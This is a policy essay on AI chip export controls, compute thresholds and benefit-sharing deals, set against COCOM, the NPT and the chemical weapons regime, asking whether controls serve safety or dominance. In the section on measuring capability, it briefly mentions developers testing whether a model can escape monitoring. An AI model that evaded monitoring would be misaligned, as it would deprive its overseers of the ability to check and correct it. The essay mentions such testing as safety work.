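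By 2025, 10²⁶ operations had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The threshold was practical because governments could require an audit before training began, and it left most developers unaffected, since only a few companies could afford such runs, perhaps once or twice a year. But it used training compute as a proxy for capability, which was itself a proxy for risk, and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations.

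A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is now a poor proxy for capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes his remark that many used "considerably less" and calls this really bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, a regulator who looked only for runs above 10²⁶ would miss several very capable models.

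Better algorithms are the main cause. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 3, the cluster of 760 H100s could, after three years of progress, train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in about five months instead of ten years. At a factor of 60, it would need two months after one year of progress.

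Developers can also make models more capable with little or no extra training compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways. A model can spend longer on each answer, which uses no training compute. A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model through further training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. The paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

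Anthropic has wanted a lower threshold since June 2026. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company now proposes 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that rules should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. David Sacks objects that 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, and that the threshold would burden small developers and favor rich laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

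Kaplan's disclosure, which came four days after Sacks spoke, undermines the comparison with leading models but not the worry about small developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though Anthropic is also large enough to afford the legal costs.

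A threshold that no longer matches the danger is weak evidence of what officials intended. They may have chosen 10²⁶ operations in good faith, before better algorithms made dangerous models possible with less compute. How they respond once they learn the threshold is outdated will be better evidence, particularly if they tighten limits on foreign compute while leaving a domestic threshold too high to cover their own companies' models.

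### Measuring capability directly

A trigger could instead be based on tests of what a model can do. The safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for stronger security or limits on release when a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Similarly, the American testing order of June 2026 covers models based on their cyber capability.

Developers still disagree about what to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's errors as it learns to predict text in the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

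Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that its measure, pretraining loss, doesn't capture reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model gets better at tasks by practising them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would test what a finished model can do and whether it can escape monitoring, and would track how much AI contributes to building its successors.

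Capability tests have weaknesses too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects that they can't detect failures nobody has thought to look for. The tests may also come too late, since someone has to train a model before anyone can test it. Barnett argues that a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, because the files are easy to copy. A careful regulator would probably use compute to decide which developers need watching and capability tests to decide what happens next.

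An export agency could let any buyer have a small cluster but allow larger purchases only if the buyer's models pass tests for dangerous biological and cyber abilities. If the same tests applied to buyers everywhere, this trigger would suggest that the controls serve safety, because the exporting state would have to keep supplying any competitor that passed, which a state seeking dominance would want to avoid.

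A rule with a capability trigger can still protect the American lead. For example, it could apply to any foreign model that scores within ten points of the best American one on a general benchmark. A safety trigger needs to test for specific dangers, and its threshold shouldn't change just because an American company has released a better model.

### Better signs than the height of the limit

One check is whether the same trigger applies to every country. Suppose a French company and a Chinese company each rent 1,000 H100s in the same Japanese data centre to train identical models. The Chinese company's contract exceeds the limit in the November 2026 rule, but that limit doesn't apply to the French company. The Chinese company couldn't avoid the limit by working through a French subsidiary. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026)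 explains that the older licence requirement for chip purchases also follows a company's headquarters, wherever its subsidiaries operate. The two models would pose the same risk if they were used in the same way, so the different treatment has to rest on what officials expect each company to do with its model.

If a government sets a limit on cluster size because it believes any larger cluster could train a dangerous model, it should lower that limit as algorithms improve and smaller clusters become able to train one.

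Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If this continues, in two years a limit of 12 million TPP will be less than a tenth as large, relative to the record, as it is now. A government seeking dominance could then raise the limit and allow more chip sales while its companies stayed just as far ahead, but the growth of American data centres alone would give a government seeking safety no reason to raise it.

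In October 2023 BIS tried to close loopholes in the previous year's rules by changing the measures that decide which chips need a licence. That revision doesn't help distinguish safety from dominance, because any government wants its rules to work. The December 2024 rules are more informative. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes them as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. Delaying China could serve dominance, or it could serve safety by preserving a lead. A revision would point to safety alone if it came with evidence of danger, such as test results showing that models below the old limit could help someone make a pathogen.

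Exemptions for harmless uses can be evidence that a control is tied to catastrophic risk. The 2023 revision exempted some chips for consumer products, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, because BIS doesn't think they pose the same national security threat. These exemptions suggest that officials gave some thought to danger, but they also preserve a lot of business for American chipmakers, which a state seeking dominance through market share would want.

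An exemption for a harmless use in which the rival competes strongly would be better evidence that the controls serve safety. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, allows for self-driving cars. If an American rule let Chinese carmakers train driving software on as many Nvidia chips as they liked, provided officials could check how the chips were used, it would be hard to explain as an attempt to stay ahead.

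### When nationality is a risk factor

The obvious defence of a nationality trigger is that some governments would use powerful AI for dangerous military purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its 2023 rules as restricting China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". In the November 2026 rule, it warned that computing power could support weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and cyberattacks. Where a company is headquartered could matter even if the company is civilian, because the government there might demand access to its models and American officials might never find out.

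This defence is partly right. The risk from a dangerous model depends on who controls it, and a safety policy should take that into account. But this supports a stricter limit for some countries much better than it supports having no limit for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a domestic laboratory has a risk of 1 from accidents and 1 from deliberate misuse, while a rival's laboratory has a risk of 1 from accidents and 5 from misuse. The totals are 2 and 6, so the rival's laboratory is three times as dangerous. That could justify a much lower limit abroad, but the domestic laboratory would still account for a quarter of the combined risk.

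Military advantage is also different from catastrophe. An AI system that helps design a pandemic virus threatens everyone, while one that helps a navy plan its supply routes mostly changes who would win a war. Preventing the second is a normal aim of national security policy, but it has more to do with staying ahead than with catastrophic risk. The November 2026 rule mixes the two kinds of harm. It lists "algorithmic theft", whose immediate victim is the company with the better algorithms, as a danger alongside weapons of mass destruction.

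The choice of countries is limited evidence of the controls' purpose. Perkins Coie's list of the arms-embargoed countries includes Haiti, Somalia and the Central African Republic, none of which is close to building a frontier model. Neither fear of AI catastrophe nor fear of competition explains their inclusion. BIS seems to have used an existing list, so the nationality trigger may partly reflect legal convenience.

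A nationality trigger should therefore count as uninformative on its own. If officials defend it by citing their country's superiority, it should count as pointing to either dominance or safety through a lead. The military argument for the trigger would be more convincing if the limits varied with evidence about each buyer, with stricter limits for a supplier to a weapons programme than for a maker of translation software. At present, the trigger applies to a company in Beijing however safe its models are.

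## Fourth test: is access offered in exchange for safety commitments?

The fourth test is whether a control has an exit condition, meaning something a restricted state or company could do to end the restriction, and whether a rival could ever meet it. A government that withholds chips because it fears what a buyer would do with them should be willing to sell once the buyer can show that it is safe. Proof of safety would give the government no reason to sell if its aim were to stay ahead, because a careful competitor takes as many customers as a reckless one.

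The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a bargain of this kind for nuclear technology, and two academic proposals, Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement, would extend the idea to AI. States that accept restrictions would get chips, models or other gains from AI in return, an arrangement usually called benefit-sharing.

### Could a rival ever meet the condition?

Suppose a government announced that any company in the world could buy 50,000 advanced chips if the company let inspectors monitor its large training runs, passed tests for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, and reported accidents within a week. The offer would be clear evidence that the government's chip controls serve safety, because a state seeking dominance would not want to make an offer that its strongest competitor might accept.

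American rules contain nothing similar. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, so a Chinese company could escape it only by moving its headquarters out of China. China could leave the list of arms-embargoed countries, but it is on that list largely because of sanctions that Congress passed after the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The president can lift those sanctions by reporting progress on political reform in China or by declaring that lifting them is in the national interest, neither of which concerns AI safety.

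A government can also publish a condition for lifting its controls that nobody can meet, such as proof that a company's models will never reach an army. One way to detect this is to check whether the exporting country's own companies could meet the condition. If OpenAI and Google couldn't, the government probably doesn't intend to grant access.

The absence of an exit condition is weaker evidence than its presence. Officials who fear a catastrophe may withhold chips until they have a reliable way to check a rival's promises. Someone who wants a lead for the sake of safety might refuse to sell on any terms, because more chips would help even a well-behaved rival catch up. So a missing exit condition usually points to either dominance or safety through a lead, and only if the government has had time to write one.

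### What the seller asks for

Of the things a seller might want in return for chips, only safety standards and inspection are direct evidence of a safety purpose. They are better evidence if the seller accepts them too, because some safety commitments would mainly handicap a competitor. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give an example in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Open-source models are hard to control after release, so Washington could reasonably ask Beijing to restrict them. But almost all of China's models are open source, and Beijing would see the request as a way to hold back its companies. The United States places no such restriction on its own developers, and its 2025 AI Action Plan praised open models for their "geostrategic value".

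States want to prevent the theft and diversion of chips whether they seek safety or dominance, so it matters whom the terms keep out. Terms that require a buyer to screen all customers, regardless of nationality, would stop a terrorist group or a criminal gang, so they are some evidence of a safety purpose. If the terms keep out only companies from one rival country, they don't show which purpose the state has.

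Money, investment and political alignment do not make a dangerous model safer. A demand for political alignment usually points to dominance, since it draws other countries into the seller's bloc. A demand for money may only mean that the government wants revenue, which is neither a safety goal nor a dominance goal.

### Fifteen per cent of the H20

The August 2025 deal over Nvidia's H20 is the clearest case of the US government granting access in exchange for money. After the Trump administration reversed its April ban on the chip, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China, in return for export licences. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down.

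If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April, a payment to the US government in August didn't make it safer. A fee could serve safety if officials set it according to the danger, as with a tax on pollution, or spent it on inspections. But Nvidia and the government seem to have negotiated only the amount.

The payment was also legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. The administration could argue that the payment was neither a tax nor a fee because the companies had volunteered to make it. A court was unlikely to settle the matter, because the companies best placed to sue were the ones that wanted the licences. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a rule requiring the payment.

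The public argument was mostly about whether selling chips to China or withholding them would keep the United States ahead. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Huang persuaded Trump that it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to go without them. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Opponents, including former officials from Trump's first administration, called the sales a "strategic misstep" that endangered America's "economic and military edge".

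Neither side emphasized one safety argument for selling. If China relied on American chips, it would have more to lose by breaking a future agreement on AI. A government that believed this would want to sell in a way that kept its leverage for a safety agreement, but Lutnick described the H20's return as part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, partly because it reminded them of the nineteenth-century opium trade, and they told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, Phenomenal World reports, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

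### The terms for the H200

In December 2025 Trump offered China a much better chip, the H200, for a larger share of 25 per cent. He said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The rule that BIS issued in January 2026 set out what an exporter must show before officials will consider a licence case by case:

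- The sale will not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test samples from each shipment there, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.
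- The chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
- The buyer will screen remote users, and the exporter will give BIS a list of those from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.)

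The first two conditions protect American supply. BIS said it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Under the cap, a Chinese company that adopted every known safety practice would get no more chips than a careless one.

The ban on weapons uses addresses a catastrophic risk, but it applies only to what the buyer intends. A company could train a general model that is good at designing pathogens, release it without testing, and still comply, as long as it hadn't intended the chips for weapons. An exit condition written for safety would require testing before release.

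The condition on model weights is closer to a safety commitment. Read literally, it could stop a customer of a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model trained on rented H200s. Safety researchers who worry about open models might welcome that, since nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. But Chinese open models also compete with American ones, so a state seeking dominance would welcome the restriction too.

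The licences could have supplied a lot of compute. Washington approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so 75,000 of them have roughly 1.2 billion TPP, or 99 times the limit that BIS later set for remote access. At 40 per cent of top speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. A government that wanted a lead for safety reasons would be unlikely to have offered this much compute for a quarter of the revenue, even with a cap that kept American customers ahead. The arrangement therefore suggests that the aim was dominance through market share, or just revenue. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* lists profit from the sales among the policy's aims.

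The government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff on imports, which avoids the most obvious legal problem with the H20 deal. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, and the chips enter the United States, where they undergo a required laboratory test, before going to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule. A court might still decide that a duty on chips passing through the country is in effect an export tax. The tariff law is also meant for imports that threaten national security, so it is odd to apply it to chips that are about to leave the country.

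China again let in far fewer chips than Washington had approved. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it raised about $600 million, twelve times Astral Codex Ten's estimate of what BIS spends a year on policing chips.

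On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. It may have been a response to Beijing's restrictions or to political pressure at home. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's China sales faced "heightened scrutiny" in the US after Huang's resignation the week before. Because the reason is unknown, the halt is not evidence about the purpose of the controls.

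### Access for partners

American officials who care about safety might still have left safety terms out of the China deals because they don't trust Chinese promises. This explanation is much weaker for friendly countries that want American chips and would accept inspectors to get them.

The Gulf states are the best example. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States, and to prevent American technology from being diverted. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 had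 already cut back its ties to Chinese suppliers under American pressure.

The announced terms therefore covered investment, diversion and alignment, but not tests for dangerous models or a right to inspect training runs. Washington had a lot of leverage before it approved the chips, and could have asked for both without losing much of its lead, so their absence is better evidence against a safety purpose than the same gap in the H200 rule. But the United States didn't require these things of its own developers either, and may have seen no point in asking more of its partners.

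Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. The packages must include measures to secure the models and must comply with export controls, but the order's stated aim is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from US adversaries. The AI Action Plan offers exports to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", which makes political alignment the condition for access.

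Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. Fifteen countries had signed its declaration by June 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an admiring essay by Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser. Partners contribute assets such as Qatari capital or Israeli chip design and gain a share in joint projects. Fedasiuk hopes that some members will also work on AI literacy and on ways to verify where content comes from, but he doesn't describe these as conditions of membership. He considers it an advantage that a country that builds on American chips, cloud platforms and models would face high costs for decades if it switched. That leverage could improve safety, but only if Washington used it to ask for safety commitments.

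Political alignment doesn't guarantee access either. Singapore was an early signatory of Pax Silica, yet in November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going there, and to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The agency cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). That risk could become a real exit condition if BIS published the level at which it would end the requirement. For now, the dependable way to avoid the requirement is to have an American parent company, because the rule excludes qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, as Morrison Foerster explain.

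### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, so they had several chances to link chip access to safety commitments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, after the Beijing summit in May, China confirmed the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. According to Stan, the US trade representative said that chip controls had not come up.

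In Washington in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to continue working through a Board of Trade.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI needed "minimum guardrails", but Trump said they "didn't get into the definition". They made no breakthrough on chip controls, which Washington had tightened three days earlier, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of these announced outcomes included an offer of chips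 in exchange for a safety commitment.

Some people who want the talks to succeed would approve of keeping chip controls out of them. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides should share methods for testing and controlling models without bargaining, and they reject trading better chips for limits on Chinese open-source models. They point out that in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and neither made his country's restraint depend on the other's. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter chip controls, also wants to keep them out of the safety talks, though he hopes for an agreement that would constrain AI development in both countries.

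This is a reasonable case for keeping the subjects apart, at least until the two governments trust each other more, but it would be stronger if Washington refused to bargain over chips in general. Washington had already traded access for magnets and money, and it may have adjusted enforcement to protect relations with Beijing. Trump suggested in November that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The administration was also divided over how far to restrict China, according to IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). Because Washington will bargain over chips for so many other reasons but not for safety, safety probably isn't its main purpose.

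Beijing might well have refused an offer. It was already turning away H200s, and Asia Times describes a Chinese consensus that more curbs would only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. A rejected offer would still have been evidence about Washington's purpose if Washington had believed there was a real chance Beijing would accept. Even a state seeking dominance could make an offer it was sure would be refused.

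### When the buyer keeps the chips

The strongest practical objection to any exchange is that the buyer keeps the chips even if its commitments lapse. It could accept inspectors, then send them home once the chips arrive. A government that sincerely wanted safety might refuse to trade for this reason alone.

The simplest remedy is to deliver in stages. Suppose a buyer will receive 100,000 chips in ten equal batches, as long as it keeps its commitments:

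| Batches delivered | Chips the buyer keeps if it defects | Chips it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 9 | 90,000 | 10,000 |

The seller's leverage starts out high but almost disappears once deliveries end, so deliveries would have to continue indefinitely. Chips age, which helps preserve that leverage because the buyer keeps needing new ones. At the recent growth rate of the largest data centres, a fixed stock of chips would shrink, relative to those data centres, to less than a tenth of its initial size after two years.

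This protects a lead better than it protects against catastrophe. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress Barnett cites, two years from now 10,000 chips could train a model that needs 90,000 today. The defector would be further behind the leader but more dangerous than before. A seller that cared about safety would therefore want to keep the early batches small, however far ahead it was.

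Remote access is much easier to reverse than a sale. The seller can keep the chips in its own data centres, monitor how customers use them, and cut off a customer within minutes. But it can't take back a model that a customer has already trained and downloaded, so the monitoring has to happen during training.

American policy in 2026 made little use of this advantage. The January rule opened the way for Chinese companies to own tens of thousands of H200s, while the November rule required a licence for data centres that rented those companies the equivalent of about 760 H200s. The November rule may have been stricter because overseas data centres may hold faster chips than the H200 and their operators may not answer to Washington. The rules also had different authors; BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule. But a government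 that planned to offer access in exchange for safety commitments would probably have made supervised rental easier than ownership.

Hardware limits would let the seller keep some control over the chips after delivery. A monthly licence lock would disable the chips soon after their owner expelled the inspectors, unless the owner had found a way around the lock. But China's reaction to the H20 suggests that it wouldn't accept a lock under American control.

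The seller can also break the agreement, so a buyer that had opened its laboratories in exchange for chips would want protection from reversals like those over the H20. The safest exchange would be one that either side could stop without losing much, such as a month of supervised computing for a month of inspections.

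## Checking the tests against older control regimes

If the four tests gave the same answers for every control regime, they would not help judge chip controls. Older regimes offer a check because people broadly agree on what some of them were for. The Western governments in COCOM wanted to hold back a military rival. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 exists to protect the ozone layer, which shields everyone from ultraviolet radiation. The nuclear and chemical weapons regimes are harder to classify. They restrict weapons that could kill huge numbers of people, but many developing countries complain that they also preserve the advantages of the states that had the technology first.

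For these regimes, dominance means keeping one state or bloc ahead in the controlled technology instead of in AI.

### COCOM, 1949 to 1994

Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, in November 1949. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, the members had no treaty and probably no written agreement, only an understanding that they would follow rules adopted unanimously. COCOM eventually had 17 members, and its targets included the Soviet Union, the other Warsaw Pact countries and China, according to a US House of Representatives report.

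COCOM fails the test of self-restriction because its members restricted their own exporters but not their own armed forces. An American company needed permission to sell an advanced computer to Moscow, but COCOM did not limit how many the Pentagon could buy.

CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War export control committee, restricted goods based on their military usefulness and destination. Its embargo list grew to about 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. The list shrank because the war had ended, relations with Moscow had improved, and European members wanted more trade, not because the goods had become less dangerous. Until 1957, members kept stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union.

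COCOM had no exit condition tied to safety, so the Soviet Union could not have ended the embargo by accepting inspectors or limiting its arsenal. COCOM did allow exceptions for single sales, and in 1977 it turned down only 31 of 1,087 requests. But the exceptions went to Western exporters, who had to apply again for each new sale. The members dissolved COCOM in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

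The test of who decides gives a misleading answer for COCOM. Every voting member belonged to the Western side, and one objection was enough to block a sale. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that COCOM refused in 1977. On a simple reading, the requirement for unanimous decisions was an outside check on American power, because no single government was in charge and, as CIA analysts noted, any member could veto COCOM's operations.

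French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that commercial rivalry strongly influenced COCOM's decisions. They suspected members of blocking sales until their own companies had similar products. In 1976, American exporters made 457 of the 1,057 requests and none of the 36 that were refused. That fits their suspicion, but the United States also had the strictest national controls, so its weakest applications may never have reached COCOM. Foreign businessmen also accused Washington of delaying their requests in order to help American competitors, but congressional auditors found that some American officials didn't know the deadlines.

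An outside check is therefore good evidence of a safety purpose only if some of the people with a vote have nothing to gain from the lead. A chip-control group made up only of American allies would have COCOM's weakness, though it might still stop Washington from abusing its power over them.

The lead-as-safety argument also applies to COCOM. According to the National Academies, Congress wanted in 1949 to avoid giving potential enemies the means to make war. Someone who believed that a weaker Soviet Union was less likely to start a war could have supported every feature of COCOM for the sake of peace. The tests can't rule out that motive, so they can only show that COCOM served either dominance or safety through a lead.

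### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The treaty text, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

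They get two main promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits every member to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of it. Article VI commits every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

**Self-restriction.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) puts much lighter duties on the five nuclear-weapon states than on other members. The five may not help other countries get the bomb, but a state seeking nuclear dominance would withhold that help anyway. *The NPT after New York*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, points out that Article VI sets no timetable for disarmament. The treaty does not require inspections in the five states, according to the Arms Control Association. All five have volunteered some facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of these to inspect. The IAEA's *Safeguards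 agreements* reports that by May 2023 another 182 states had agreements covering all their nuclear material. This imbalance points either to dominance or to safety through keeping a lead.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gets a mixed result on the test of who decides. International inspectors are a check on Washington, which can't simply declare that a country has diverted uranium and expect to be believed. But the treaty's leading states kept the most important power, control over changes to the rules. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

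Suppliers make many of the practical decisions outside the treaty. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agree by consensus on export guidelines, which are not legally binding, and each government then makes its own licensing decisions. Unlike COCOM, the group includes the United States' main rivals, Russia and China, so the United States and its allies can't rewrite the guidelines on their own. On balance, the nuclear regime's result on this test is weak evidence that it serves safety.

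The triggers for controls on peaceful nuclear trade mostly point to safety. Suppliers ask for safeguards when they export material or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. For goods that also have other uses, the Nuclear Suppliers Group considers whether countries seeking a bomb have tried to buy them and whether controls would work. These criteria are about danger, and Japan, an American ally, has to accept inspectors just as Iran does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off is an exception because it sorts states by when they tested a bomb, not by how careful they are.

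**Exchange.** A state without nuclear weapons can qualify for nuclear supplies by placing all its nuclear activities under safeguards. A rival could meet that condition, so the regime's written rules suggest that it serves safety.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has not applied its safeguards rule equally. The United States created the group in direct response to India's 1974 nuclear test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In 1992 the group made safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear activities a condition of supply, which effectively cut off India, Pakistan and Israel. In September 2008 it exempted India alone. The United States had sought the exemption because it wanted its own nuclear trade with India, according to Squassoni (2008), *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*.

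India got access to nuclear trade without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) mentions India's safety commitments, which included separating civilian facilities from military ones and not transferring uranium enrichment or spent-fuel reprocessing technology. But these terms were easier than those NPT members had accepted. An analyst who had read only the group's 1992 rule would not have known how far members could relax it for a friendly country.

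### The complaint that the promises were not kept

The non-weapon states have complained about both halves of the bargain. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, blamed the "extended failure" to disarm for straining the bargain (*Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). It asked for deadlines and regular reports on how many warheads each weapon state has. A few days later, it objected to "undue restrictions" on peaceful technology through "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". In a separate statement, it asked the five weapon states to accept the same full inspections as everyone else.

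The complaint about disarmament is strong. More than half a century after the treaty, all five states still have nuclear weapons, and the Royal Swedish Academy says all five are modernising them, although the American and Russian arsenals are much smaller than in the 1980s.

The complaint about peaceful technology is harder to judge. The NSG says that almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, and that its own participants must give the same assurances when they import. This would be a good answer if outsiders could check it, but participants share their refusal notices only with each other.

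The suppliers also have reason to be cautious. India's 1974 nuclear explosion showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. A state can also leave the NPT with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The nuclear bargain therefore has the same weakness as selling chips to a buyer who might later expel the inspectors.

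The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The main cause was a dispute over Iran rather than disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement to improve the review process. This obstruction by a restricted state and its partners makes it harder to blame the West alone for the regime's troubles.

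### A chemical ban and a supplier club

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires the self-restriction that the NPT lacks. Every member must give up chemical weapons and destroy any it owns. The United States, which had one of the two largest stockpiles, finished destroying its declared weapons in July 2023.

All four tests suggest that the Chemical Weapons Convention serves safety. An international organisation in The Hague inspects members' sites, including American ones, although the US law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Whether a chemical is banned depends on its intended use, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling a shell. The convention restricts trade in the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, so a country gains access by joining. Article XI requires members to implement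 the convention without hampering one another's economic or technological development.

The Australia Group makes the chemical regime look less equal. This informal group of supplier governments began meeting in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with imported materials. Its members coordinate export controls on chemicals and equipment that could help make such weapons, and they continued to do so after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. A supplier can therefore still refuse an order from a country that has given up chemical weapons and accepted inspectors.

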